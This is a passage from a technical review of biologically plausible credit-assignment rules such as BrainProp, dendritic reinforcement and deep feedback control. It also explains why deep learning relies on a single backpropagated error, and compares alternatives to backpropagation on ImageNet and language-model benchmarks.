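The framework builds on two earlier models, each with a single hidden layer. Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen published AGREL (attention-gated reinforcement learning) in 2005. AuGMEnT (attention-gated memory tagging), from 2015, extended it to tasks that require working memory and have delayed rewards. Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema extended AGREL to any number of layers in *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018). They tested the deeper version on harder tasks in *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020) and called it BrainProp.

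BrainProp processes an image in five steps:

1. Activity travels up the network. The activity q of each output unit is the network's estimate of the reward for choosing that output.
2. One output wins. In 98% of cases this is the most active one, and otherwise the network draws an output at random, favouring the more active ones.
3. The winner sends feedback down through the layers, and the other outputs stay silent. Neurons that the image did not activate do not pass the feedback on.
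4. The network receives a reward r of 1 if the choice was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The reward prediction error, D = r − qₛ, where s is the chosen output, goes to every synapse.
5. Each weight changes by Δwᵢⱼ = η D fᵢ φ′(zᵢ) hⱼ.

As before, hⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron and φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of the receiving neuron's response. For the simple neurons in BrainProp, the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. The new factor fᵢ is the feedback that reaches neuron i. It depends on which output was chosen but not on whether the choice was right, so the feedback connections don't have to carry an error.

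### Why the product is a gradient

BrainProp tries to reduce the squared prediction error of the chosen output, L = ½(r − qₛ)². The backpropagated error at that output is qₛ − r = −D, and at every other output it is zero. Further down, backpropagation computes

δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ,

while the feedback in BrainProp follows

fᵢ = Σₖ wₖᵢ φ′(zₖ) fₖ,

starting from a value of 1 at the chosen output and 0 at the others. Suppose that δₖ = −D φ′(zₖ) fₖ holds for every neuron k in one layer. Substituting this into the first formula gives δᵢ = −D φ′(zᵢ) fᵢ for the layer below. The relation holds at the output, so it holds in every layer. A gradient step, −η δᵢ hⱼ, is therefore η D fᵢ φ′(zᵢ) hⱼ, which is BrainProp's update.

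The proof works because backpropagation multiplies and adds errors without otherwise changing them. If only one output has an error, that error is a common factor in every neuron's δ, so a broadcast can deliver it separately. With several output errors there is no common factor, so the feedback connections would have to carry the errors themselves.

To see what each signal adds, we can give the two-neuron network a second output. Output A is still h₁ − h₂, and the new output B is h₁ + h₂. Both weights start at 0.5, so A is 0 and B is 1. The correct choice is A.

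The network chooses B and gets no reward, so D = −1. Feedback from B is +1 to both neurons, and with a learning rate of 0.1 both weights fall to 0.4. If the network had chosen A, D would have been +1, with feedback of +1 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, so the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4. The two changes together would give 0.5 and 0.3. Backpropagation reaches these weights in one step because it uses the target values for both outputs, 1 for A and 0 for B.

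Without the broadcast, choosing B would raise both weights and strengthen the wrong answer. A plain three-factor rule, which lacks the feedback, would raise both weights equally after a correct choice of A, leaving A's activity at zero. The network also needs to make some choices at random. If it always picked the more active output, and only the two lower weights could change, B's activity would shrink by a fifth each time but never drop below A's, so the network would never try A.

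The feedback also removes most of the noise that makes a single broadcast number so inefficient. With random noise in N neurons, the variance of the estimated gradient was (N + 1) times the squared length of the true one. With BrainProp's feedback, the only randomness left is the choice of output. Suppose the network chose among C outputs with equal probability, and let g_c be the gradient for output c. Multiplying each update by C makes it correct on average, and its variance is then

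C Σ|g_c|² − |Σ g_c|².

If the gradients for different outputs are perpendicular, this equals (C − 1) times the squared length of the full gradient. The factor now depends on the number of possible answers instead of the number of neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and ten possible answers, it falls from 1,001 to 9.

### The price of trial and error

BrainProp needs less training than this in practice, because it doesn't choose at random. Once the network has learned most images, its error signals come mainly from the images it still gets wrong. The table compares BrainProp with backpropagation in a convolutional network with eight hidden layers. An epoch is one pass through all the training images.

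| Task | Classes | BrainProp accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | BrainProp epochs | Backpropagation epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.9% | 88.5% | 105 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.6% | 63.4% | 218 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 47.5% | 47.4% | 328 | 101 |

Pozzi and colleagues report that BrainProp needs 1 to 3.5 times as many epochs as backpropagation, but one of their results is above that range. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-100 with locally connected layers, which are closer to biology than convolutional layers because every neuron has its own weights. BrainProp took 229 epochs to reach 30.0% accuracy, and backpropagation took 43 to reach 31.5%. The two methods used different loss functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning by trial and error.

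BrainProp struggles with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Scalable Biologically Plausible Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a nine-layer network on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network chose at random 2% of the time, so a random choice hit the right class on average once in 50,000 presentations. With about 1,200 training images per class, this happened roughly once every 42 epochs for each class. The network therefore had to discover most correct classes by unlearning one wrong answer after another.

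With a learning rate of 0.05, two of the five runs became unstable in the first epoch and two others fell to chance accuracy after more than a thousand epochs. With a rate of 0.04, three of the five runs never beat chance. The five runs averaged 8.55% accuracy, so the two that learned must have averaged about 21%.

The researchers then introduced the classes one at a time. Training moved on to the next class once the network had correctly classified at least 75% of the last 25 images of the newest class, or after 15 epochs. From the tenth class on, the newest class made up 30% of the images and the one before it 10%. All runs were now stable, and accuracy rose to 30.2% after an average of 478 epochs.

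This curriculum also helped backpropagation, which doesn't have to discover classes. Its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.4%, and training took 83 epochs. With the same curriculum, BrainProp was 13 points less accurate and took almost six times as long to train. BrainProp's results are still the best in this group of models by a wide margin, even though the network was never given the correct answer after a mistake.

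Other researchers have used the older rule in new settings. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) applies a multi-layer version of AGREL to spiking neurons. Van den Berg's thesis, *Biologically plausible reinforcement learning of deep cognitive processing* (2025), extends this kind of learning to deeper networks with memory.

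### What the cortex would have to provide

BrainProp's feedback fits some findings on attention. Feedback raises the activity of sensory neurons that contributed to a chosen action, with a much larger effect on neurons that the stimulus already drives well. But the proof above requires each feedback weight to equal the corresponding forward weight. The rule changes both by the same amount, so any initial difference stays the same size and matters less as the weights grow. In the 2020 derivation, Pozzi and colleagues assume equal weights. They think the match holds between cortical columns, which are groups of hundreds of cells, and not between individual neurons.

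NeurIPS, which published *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (2020), asked in its meta-review for clearer limits on the paper's claims. The reviewers pointed out that the paper left the core of AGREL unchanged, that its model covers only choices of one option from a list, and that it does not explain how weights become symmetric or how feedback and feedforward signals coincide in time. The restriction to single choices matters for movement, which usually requires many muscles to act at once.

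The model also suggests that the opposite dendritic signals Francioni and colleagues recorded in helpful and unhelpful neurons could come from feedback that marks the neurons responsible for the *current movement*, rather than from an error signal. A broadcast that was positive when the striped pattern approached the target and negative when it retreated would then strengthen the helpful neurons and weaken the unhelpful ones, as the mice's learning required.

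Moving the target to the other side could distinguish the two explanations. The same turn would then increase the error instead of reducing it, so a dendritic error signal should reverse. Feedback that only identifies the neurons producing the current movement should stay the same.

### Reward and spikes within one dendrite

The same credit assignment problem exists inside a single neuron if its branches can fire on their own. Dendritic branches can produce NMDA spikes, long voltage plateaus named after the glutamate receptors that generate them. If a neuron fires and a reward follows, the synapses on a branch need a signal indicating whether that branch contributed.

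Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2012), in *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning*, compared two learning rules in a model neuron with 40 dendritic branches, or zones. Under zone reinforcement, a synapse combines the reward with events in its own zone. Each zone learns as if it were alone, so the activity of the other 39 adds noise to learning. Under cell reinforcement, the synapse also receives information about spikes at the cell body, which in a real neuron travel back up the dendrite.

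Both rules follow the gradient of expected reward on average, but they differ in how they treat an NMDA event that doesn't affect the cell body's voltage. For example, an event during a zone's 50-millisecond plateau may leave that voltage unchanged if another event soon extends the plateau. Zone reinforcement still gives credit or blame to the event that had no effect. Cell reinforcement multiplies the synaptic change by the event's effect on the probability of the observed spikes, which is zero in this case.

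Schiess and colleagues tested the rules on a neuron that had to stay silent for half a second, with a penalty for any spike. Cell reinforcement learned much faster but wasn't always reliable. In one run, its performance dropped sharply after the 397th presentation. The calculation divides by the probability of the observed spikes, so an unlikely spike pattern can cause a very large weight change.

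Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2016), in *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites*, turned this into a rule that works continuously. Its main part has four factors:

Δw ∝ (R − R₀) × (actual firing − firing expected without this branch's NMDA spike) × (dendritic activity) × (presynaptic input).

R is +1 or −1 and arrives at the end of the trial, and the constant R₀ sets the balance between reward and punishment. If the reward is positive and the cell body fires more than it would have without the branch's plateau, the synapses that helped start the plateau strengthen. The plateau allows a synapse to get credit for a spike at the cell body more than 50 milliseconds later.

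With the four-factor rule, the neuron learned to fire for two random input patterns and stay silent for two others after about 1,000 presentations. Reward-modulated STDP, a three-factor rule based on the relative timing of the two connected neurons' spikes, failed at this task. It did better with the NMDA spikes switched off, so dendritic spikes can make learning harder if the rule ignores them. With the four-factor rule, the neuron also learned to detect the direction of a moving input. On a harder task, it usually learned to respond to a black circle and a blue diamond but not to a black diamond or a blue circle, which a neuron that only sums its inputs cannot do.

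The researchers also removed the reward to test the neuron-specific terms alone. During training, an outside signal forced the cell body to spike at three chosen times. With the full rule, the neuron later reproduced those times to within 3 milliseconds, but without the dendritic term the error was 14 milliseconds. The neuron-specific terms therefore solve the credit problem within the cell, and the reward signals whether the cell's chance variations in firing were worth keeping. These simulations don't explain how a neuron deep in a network would learn what its spikes did to the output, because the reward depends directly on the neuron's own spikes.

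These results contrast with those of Safaai and colleagues, who found that giving each branch its own error mattered much less than giving each neuron its own. The difference may come from the NMDA spikes. A small weight change can make a plateau appear or vanish, so a rule that ignores the plateaus can easily change the neuron's output in ways it does not account for.

### Sending only the sign of the error

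In BrainProp, the broadcast sets whether the marked synapses strengthen or weaken. In *Sign and relevance learning* (Daryanavard and Porr, 2021), feedback instead gives each neuron only the direction of change, which Daryanavard and Porr compare with the way calcium determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. A broadcast sets the amount of change, much as serotonin or dopamine controls the speed of learning.

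Each neuron computes its sign by adding up the signs of the neurons it feeds, weighted by its connections to them, and passes on only the sign of the result. The amount comes from the output error E, which goes to every layer at once. Each neuron multiplies E by the sum of its weights to the next layer and takes the absolute value, so the amount differs between neurons and only E is a pure broadcast.

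Discarding the sizes can move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose a neuron feeds two others with weights of 1 and 0.9, and the true effects of these two on the output are +0.1 and −1. The neuron's true effect is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, but using only the signs gives 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. Even when the sign is right, the size can be far off. If the two true effects were +1 and −1, the neuron's effect would be 0.1, but the broadcast amount would be 1.9 times E, which is 19 times too large.

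Daryanavard and Porr tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to follow a line. Light sensors underneath detected when it strayed, and a camera looked ahead. The network had 240 inputs and ten hidden layers of 13 to 4 neurons, and it learned to steer before the sensors registered a mistake. In a trial at the lowest learning rate, the robot succeeded after 42 seconds, compared with 333 seconds for ordinary gradient descent. At the highest rate, the times were 12 and 32 seconds, though the researchers did not check for success before 12 seconds. Ten repeats at each of five learning rates also favoured the new method.

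Some of this advantage may come from larger steps. In the published equations, the error enters the update twice, once in the amount and once in a separate factor for the robot's response, so the method takes larger steps when errors are large. The first-layer weights moved about 7 units from their starting values, compared with about 2 for gradient descent. Both methods did best at the highest learning rates. The robot experiment shows that this rough feedback is enough for a simple steering task, but a fair comparison with gradient descent would match the step sizes.

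### A correction broadcast by a controller

In the models so far, feedback changes only the weights. In deep feedback control, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2021, feedback first drives the network to the correct output, and the synapses then learn from the resulting change in activity.

A controller compares the output with its target and keeps increasing a correction u until the two match, much as a thermostat turns up the heat. The correction has one value per output and goes to every neuron in the network. Each neuron i weights it with its own feedback connections Qᵢ, in a separate dendritic compartment, so its voltage settles at

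vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ + Qᵢu.

The weights then change in proportion to the difference this makes to the neuron's firing, φ(vᵢ) − φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ), times the sending neuron's activity. As in the rule of Urbanczik and Senn, the neuron can compute both terms of the difference from its own voltages.

Suppose the original two-neuron network has weights of 0.5, feedback weights of +1 and −1, an output of h₁ − h₂ = 0 and a target of 1. The controller raises u to 0.5, which moves the activities to 1 and 0 and the output to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. The output without the controller is now 0.1, so the controller needs a smaller u on the next trial. A 2022 follow-up by Meulemans and colleagues treats making the controller's help unnecessary as the goal of learning, instead of reducing the output loss directly.

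How well this works depends on the feedback weights. With feedback weights of 0.7 and 0.3, u has to reach 2.5, and the activities rise by 1.75 and 0.75. The output and the progress per step are both correct, but the second neuron moves in the wrong direction and the total change in activity is much larger. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, raising u lowers the output, so the controller would keep raising u without ever reaching the target. Feedback alignment could learn with those weights because the output weights had time to adapt.

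Von Hünerbein and colleagues note that the updates approximate those of the Gauss–Newton method, which here means correcting the output with the smallest change in the neurons' activities. Backpropagation instead moves each neuron in proportion to its effect on the loss. The approximation depends on suitable feedback weights, which Meulemans and colleagues train with noise. In the 2022 version, forward and feedback weights can be trained at the same time. The method also works with strong feedback, unlike the model of Sacramento and colleagues. But the tests used small standard images. The controller also needs the correct output, so an animal that receives only a reward would need some other way to find its target.

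### Acetylcholine and the balance of inhibition

Other models assign different jobs to several chemicals. Aljadeff, D'amour and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical credit assignment by Hebbian, neuromodulatory and inhibitory plasticity*, assume that each synapse has only part of the information about an error. They combine four kinds of plasticity: Hebbian, acetylcholine-dependent, noradrenaline-dependent, and inhibitory, the last of which restores the balance between excitation and inhibition. According to *Cortical credit assignment via neuromodulatory and inhibitory plasticity*, a talk on the same work, a neuron with this combination can reliably learn a number of associations of the same order as its theoretical capacity. A prediction about inhibitory plasticity also held when the researchers reanalysed published data. The result concerns the inputs to one neuron, so it doesn't explain how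 credit would reach deeper layers.

*Reorganizing cortical learning* (Filipovica, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives acetylcholine a more limited role, adding it to an existing model of credit assignment. Zhu develops the idea further in *Cholinergic-mediated adaptive learning in cortical microcircuits*. Both take it from adaptive training methods in machine learning, which adjust the size of each step using the recent history of the gradients. The simplest version divides each gradient by its typical size, so a weight whose gradient is usually about 0.01 and one whose gradient is usually about 1 take steps of similar size. Acetylcholine would then have the second of the three possible roles for a neuromodulator, setting the size of a change, while the neuron-specific feedback would still supply the direction. Whether acetylcholine release follows the history of a neuron's errors is an open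 question.

Two more recent models focus on how the neuron-specific feedback arrives. In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), feedback from different pathways controls the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites, which in turn controls bursts and plasticity. The network learns continuously on both image recognition and reward-driven tasks. Zenke Lab's *Breaking Balance* (2025), a summary of work led by Julian Rossbroich, proposes that feedback to inhibitory cells briefly disturbs the balance in a neuron and that this disturbance is the error. Unlike the dendritic models, this mechanism would also work in neurons without a long, separate apical dendrite.

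If inhibition carries the error, a neuromodulator that acts on the same inhibitory cells would also change the error that the neuron receives, so it could not act purely as a gate. This complication would apply to Etter's disinhibitory circuit.

A broadcast can improve learning without neuron-specific feedback, at least when only one layer has to learn. In *Models of Acetylcholine and Dopamine Signals Differentially Improve Neural Representations*, Holca-Lamarre, Lücke and Obermayer (2017) trained a network with one learning layer on handwritten digits using a Hebbian rule, then let a simulated chemical scale its learning rate. Acetylcholine rose when the network's answer was uncertain, which led more neurons to respond to the difficult digits. Dopamine took one of four values, depending on whether the network predicted a reward and whether it received one, and this sharpened the neurons'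 preferences for particular digits. Both chemicals improved accuracy. The neurons competed through inhibition, so the ones that responded most to an image also changed most, which replaced some of the missing feedback.

The tasks in the last column of the table differ too much to rank the models by, since some models describe a single neuron and others a whole network.

| Model | What is broadcast | What is neuron-specific | How they combine | Largest task solved |
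|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREL and BrainProp | Reward prediction error, one value | Feedback from the chosen output | Multiplied together | ImageNet, 1,000 classes at 64 × 64 pixels, 30.2% correct |
| Reward-modulated dendritic spikes | Delayed reward, one value | Timing of spikes in the branch and the cell body | Reward multiplies the changes built up during the trial | One neuron responding to two of four combinations of shape and colour |
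| Sign and relevance learning | Output error, one value | Sign of the change, and the weights that scale the amount | Sign multiplied by amount | Line-following by a robot, ten hidden layers |
| Deep feedback control | Controller's correction, one value per output | Each neuron's feedback weights | Weighted correction shifts the neuron's activity, and its synapses learn the shift | Classification of small images |
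| Acetylcholine or dopamine with Hebbian learning | Uncertainty or reward prediction error, one value | No feedback, only the neuron's own activity | Broadcast scales the learning rate | Handwritten digits, one learning layer |

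## Why deep learning trains on a single backpropagated error

BrainProp needs both of its signals because the feedback from the chosen output is the same whether the choice was right or wrong. Backpropagation needs only one because the error it sends to each neuron depends on how wrong the output was. This error is global in the machine-learning sense because it originates in the final loss. Deep learning relies on it mainly because it takes little computation and networks trained without it have done worse at large scale. Software and hardware designed for backpropagation add to its lead but probably don't explain most of it.

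### The price of a gradient

The most direct way to find the slope of the loss for one weight is to change that weight slightly and run the network again. For n weights this takes n + 1 runs, so a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for every training step. The result is also never exact, because small changes increase rounding error and large ones increase approximation error (*How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026).

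Reverse-mode differentiation, the general method behind backpropagation, finds all the slopes exactly in one backward sweep. According to *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), finding the whole gradient takes at most four times as much computation as running the function once, however many inputs the function has. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this result, now called the cheap gradient principle, to an observation by Phil Wolfe.

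Backpropagation needs less computation because of the order in which it multiplies. Suppose a network has three layers of 1,000 neurons, followed by the loss. The slopes between neighbouring layers form two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, and the slopes of the loss with respect to the top layer form a row of 1,000 numbers. The chain rule multiplies all three together and gives the same answer whichever end it starts from. Starting from the loss, each step multiplies a row by a matrix, which takes a million multiplications, so the two steps take two million. Starting from the input, the first step multiplies the two matrices, which takes a billion.

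The reverse order takes little compute because the loss is one number. Computing separate gradients for 100 losses would require the backward sweep to carry 100 rows and take about 100 times as much compute. Adding the losses together first brings this back to one row, which is a strong practical reason to combine all objectives into a single loss before computing any errors.

Forward-mode differentiation starts at the input, and one pass gives the slope of the loss for one weight, or along one direction in which all the weights change together. Multiplying a random direction by its slope gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average, but like other noise-based estimates it gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, work out how this affects methods that compare the loss along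 random directions. To keep the noise constant, these methods need more directions in proportion to the number of weights, and each run of a larger network also takes more compute. Compute per training step therefore grows with the square of model size, so a network ten times larger needs 100 times the compute.

The evolution-strategy runs that succeeded with 30 copies began with pretrained models. Chaubard and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and their comparisons only covered models with up to 8.44 million weights.

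The cheap gradient principle is only about the amount of arithmetic, but backpropagation also has memory and timing requirements. The backward sweep needs the results of the forward pass, which the computer has to store. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, estimate that a 32-layer language model processing eight sequences of 4,096 tokens holds about 69 gigabytes of stored activity, not counting weights. Forward mode doesn't need to store these results. Checkpointing, which stores only some results and recomputes the others, reduces the memory but takes more time. Each layer also has to wait for its error until the later layers have computed theirs. Engineers can usually manage these requirements on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), but they matter more on other hardware.

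### "How wrong" is already in the error

Most classifiers and language models end in a softmax, which turns the output scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −ln p_c, where c is the correct class. Writing it out gives L = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The slope of the second term with respect to zₖ is pₖ, and the first term contributes −1 for the correct class only. The output error is therefore

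∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ,

where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the error at that output is −0.9, and if it gives 0.9, the error is −0.1. Backpropagation only multiplies and adds these errors as it passes them back through the network, so if the activity and weights are the same, an output error nine times as large makes every earlier error nine times as large. Every neuron's error therefore already includes the information that a "how wrong" broadcast would add.

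Multiplying the errors by such a broadcast would count the same information twice. With 1 − p_c as the broadcast number, −0.9 becomes −0.81 and −0.1 becomes −0.01. The poorly predicted example now counts 81 times as much as the well-predicted one, instead of nine times. The result is the exact gradient of a different loss,

L = −ln p_c − (1 − p_c).

More generally, multiplying the errors by any function s(p_c) is the same as training on a loss f with f′(p_c) = −s(p_c)/p_c. A broadcast that depends only on p_c, the probability of the correct answer, can therefore change how much each example counts, but choosing a different loss could have the same effect.

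A multiplier that is the same for every example has even less effect. Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer, corrects for the typical size of each weight's gradient, so doubling every gradient leaves the weight updates almost unchanged.

The redundancy argument fails when the broadcast carries information that the loss lacks, such as whether a training example is mislabelled or will matter far more later than its loss suggests. A scalar broadcast would still only reweight examples, but the weights would reflect this new information. The argument also assumes that the loss has a gradient to backpropagate, which a reward from the outside world usually lacks.

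### Broadcast numbers in ordinary training

In practice, deep networks already train with numbers that reach every weight, which are global in the neuroscientist's sense. A typical update is

Δw = −ηₜ · min(1, c/|g|) · g,

where g is the gradient for all the weights together and |g| its length. The learning rate ηₜ follows a schedule, often rising at first and then falling. The second factor is clipping by the global gradient norm. If the limit c is 1 and the gradient has length 4, every weight's gradient shrinks to a quarter.

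These multipliers resemble a neuromodulator that sets the size of synaptic changes, the role Zhu and colleagues gave to acetylcholine. Unlike dopamine in a three-factor rule, they are never negative, so they cannot turn strengthening into weakening. Clipping limits the effect of unusually large errors, which is almost the opposite of the acetylcholine signal that Holca-Lamarre and colleagues simulated, which increased learning when the network was uncertain.

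Most learning-rate schedules depend only on the number of steps taken. Chaubard and colleagues instead halved the learning rate after 1,000 updates without improvement. This is closer to neuromodulation because it responds to performance, but it reacts over thousands of updates, whereas a burst of dopamine follows a single event.

### How close the alternatives come

In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that both did much worse than backpropagation. Methods that use only local objectives still score low. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reached 25.7% accuracy with a 16-layer convolutional network, more than three times Bartunov's result for feedback alignment.

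Other recent methods come much closer to backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size images without a backward sweep. Their network has an energy, which is lowest when each layer's activity matches the prediction from the layer below. Training takes three steps:

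1. The method nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, and the activity of all layers settles to a new balance.
2. It nudges the output slightly away from the answer, and the activity settles again.
3. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states.

In equilibrium propagation, the weight change approaches the gradient of the final loss as the nudge shrinks. The method therefore estimates the same error that backpropagation computes, and its success is evidence for training on that error. It reached 66.19% accuracy, against 67.65% for backpropagation. In *PotentialEP* (2026), it also generated small images about as well as backpropagation.

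Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, improved on direct feedback alignment by replacing its fixed random matrices with small networks, each trained to predict the label from one layer's activity. The slopes of each network convert the output error into an error for its layer. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 66.27% accuracy with the new method and 0.72% with the original, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

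For language models, the best results come from splitting the network into a few modules and giving each one its own layer-level loss. Backpropagation still runs inside each module, but no error passes between modules. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2 billion weights this way in *SOLO*, and Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 400 million weights in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*. Qin and Huang went further and computed exact errors only at the output layer, using forward-mode estimates for the layers below it.

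The table compares each method with backpropagation on the same architecture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Network | Measure | Alternative | Backpropagation | Where backpropagation remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | 10-layer convolutional network | ImageNet accuracy | 66.19% | 67.65% | Nowhere |
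| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (Lin and colleagues) | 32-layer residual network | ImageNet accuracy | 61.28% | 69.22% | Inside three modules |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (Lin and colleagues) | Small vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | 66.27% | 73.58% | Inside three modules |
| Local learning with a shared readout (Yin and colleagues) | 2-billion-weight language model | Perplexity | 21.57 | 20.93 | Inside two modules |
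| Greedy local learning (Moon and colleagues) | 400-million-weight language model | Loss per token | 2.445 | 2.418 | Inside two modules |
| Split forward gradient (Qin and Huang) | 16-million-weight language model | Perplexity | 387 | 150 | Nowhere, but the output layer's gradient is exact |

The last result is weak even in absolute terms. A simple model that counts pairs of neighbouring words reached a perplexity of 198 on the same text, and backpropagation with a better-tuned optimizer reached 75.5.

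How closely these language models match full backpropagation depends on how much backpropagation remains. With four modules instead of two, the perplexity of Yin and colleagues' largest model rose from 21.57 to 22.21, and the gap that Moon and colleagues measured more than doubled. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classifies small photographs. Their method's accuracy fell from 85.36% with four modules to 81.53% with sixteen, compared with 92.23% for backpropagation.

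These comparisons also use the same number of training tokens for each method, not the same compute. The extra prediction heads add 11–13% to the work per token in Yin and colleagues' two-module models, and 48% in Moon and colleagues' best four-module design at 400 million weights. With equal compute, the gaps would probably be wider. However, Yin and colleagues' four-module gap narrowed from 11.2% at 340 million weights to 6.1% at 2 billion. Nobody knows whether that would continue at the size of the leading models, and in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey, the largest trained systems still mostly use backpropagation or its close relatives.

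### How much is lock-in

Al Mubasher and Awad attribute part of backpropagation's success to the "hardware lottery", in which the learning rule that best fits the available machines becomes dominant. GPUs are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices, which is most of what backpropagation does, and they handle sparse updates at scattered synapses inefficiently. Deep-learning software also differentiates a single loss automatically, so anyone who wants a different learning rule has to write more code.

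Existing optimizers also favor backpropagation, because researchers developed them for accurate gradients. When Qin and Huang first trained the lower layers with noisy gradient estimates, they got a perplexity of 1,733, worse than the 668 they got by leaving those layers at their random starting values. They attribute this to Adam, which takes full-sized steps even when a weight's gradient is mostly noise. Multiplying the steps in the lower layers by 0.03 brought the perplexity down to 387. This scalar acted on one part of the network, much like a neuromodulator that acts on one brain region, and it made a large difference because the errors there were noisy.

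If lock-in were the main explanation, the alternatives would learn as well as backpropagation but run more slowly. Equilibrium propagation comes close to this pattern. In smaller tests, Kerjan and colleagues found that its settling phase worked best with about as many rounds as the network had layers, which takes a lot of computation to simulate on a GPU. But the language-model results do not fit the pattern, because the alternatives produce worse models than backpropagation even when they process the same amount of text.

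Backpropagation is not always faster on GPUs, either. Yin and colleagues split a 96-layer model into eight modules and ran each on its own GPU. Because no module waited for errors from later ones, the memory for stored activity fell from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. This allowed larger batches, with which training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best conventional schedule of the same type that they measured. On the 24-layer models they used for pretraining, however, their method ran at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of backpropagation when both used the same small batches. In another test, slowing the connection between two GPUs to 1 gigabit per second cut backpropagation's speed by 51% and their method's by 1.2%.

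Removing the backward sweep doesn't always save time or energy. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) measured the energy use of several alternatives and found that Forward-Forward, in which each layer learns from two forward passes, took longer to train and used more energy than backpropagation. Mono-Forward, another layer-by-layer method, did well on accuracy and efficiency, but only in small fully connected networks.

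#### Hardware where errors are expensive to move

The number of arithmetic operations is a good guide to energy use only if moving data takes little energy. von Hünerbein and colleagues attribute much of the energy that artificial networks use to moving data between separate hardware components. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, can keep weights and computation together, but sending an error back through the whole network loses much of that advantage. A learning rule that uses only information available at the synapse could use less energy even if it took more operations.

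The backward sweep is hard to run on some devices, such as optical processors, which perform the forward pass with light and use very little energy. According to Qin and Huang, backpropagating through them requires either sending light in the reverse direction and measuring it inside the device, or simulating the device accurately on a digital computer. Their forward-mode method would require only making small changes to the device and measuring its output, but it has so far run only on a GPU.

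Equilibrium propagation suits analogue machines because the network could settle through the physics of the device. Researchers have demonstrated versions of it in networks of resistors and on a quantum-computing company's annealing machine, all at very small scale. Kerjan and colleagues simulated their ImageNet network on GPUs and say it is unclear whether its energy function could run efficiently in hardware. No one has yet trained a large network on an analogue machine, so the case for using alternatives to backpropagation on such machines is based on the resources needed to move data.

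### Why brains might mix signals anyway

Cortical circuits seem unable to provide the matched weights and the timing that exact backpropagation needs. They may combine a broadcast with rough neuron-specific feedback because that is the best available substitute. If so, there is no reason to copy them on a computer that can calculate the exact gradient. BrainProp supports this view for learning from labelled data, since its two signals together only recover, one output at a time, the gradient that backpropagation computes in a single step.

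Animals learn under different conditions from deep networks. They see few examples, no one marks which ones matter, and they have to keep old skills while learning new ones. Etter lists difficulty accumulating knowledge step by step among the main weaknesses of standard deep learning. A hippocampal neuron can become a place cell after a single plateau potential, whereas gradient descent usually takes many small steps. An animal that learns from one event needs some signal of the event's importance, and the size of the prediction error may not be enough.

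Training a neuron on a new task can make it worse at an old one. For example, a neuron that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned task A, answering 1 to the input (1, 0), with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Task B is to answer 0 to the input (1, 1), but the neuron answers 1. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training lowers them equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The neuron now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

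A broadcast that lowers the learning rate would only make the neuron reach the same weights more slowly. If a signal instead protected w₁, on which task A depends, only w₂ would change, falling to −1, and the neuron would get both answers right. The protective signal has to differ from weight to weight, so a uniform neuromodulator could provide it only if synapses responded differently to the neuromodulator.

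Ordinary training can find the same solution without a second signal. If the training data still include the example from task A, the combined loss is lowest at weights of 1 and −1, and training on a single backpropagated error leads there. The case for a second signal is therefore strongest when the old examples are gone, or when storing and replaying them takes too much memory or compute.

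## Adding layer-level losses to the final loss

A network can receive a second error signal without any broadcast if an intermediate layer has its own objective. Training can then add the error from that objective to the error that arrives from the output. In machine learning, the layer's own error is local and the error from the output is global, but a neuroscientist would call both local.

### Two errors at one layer

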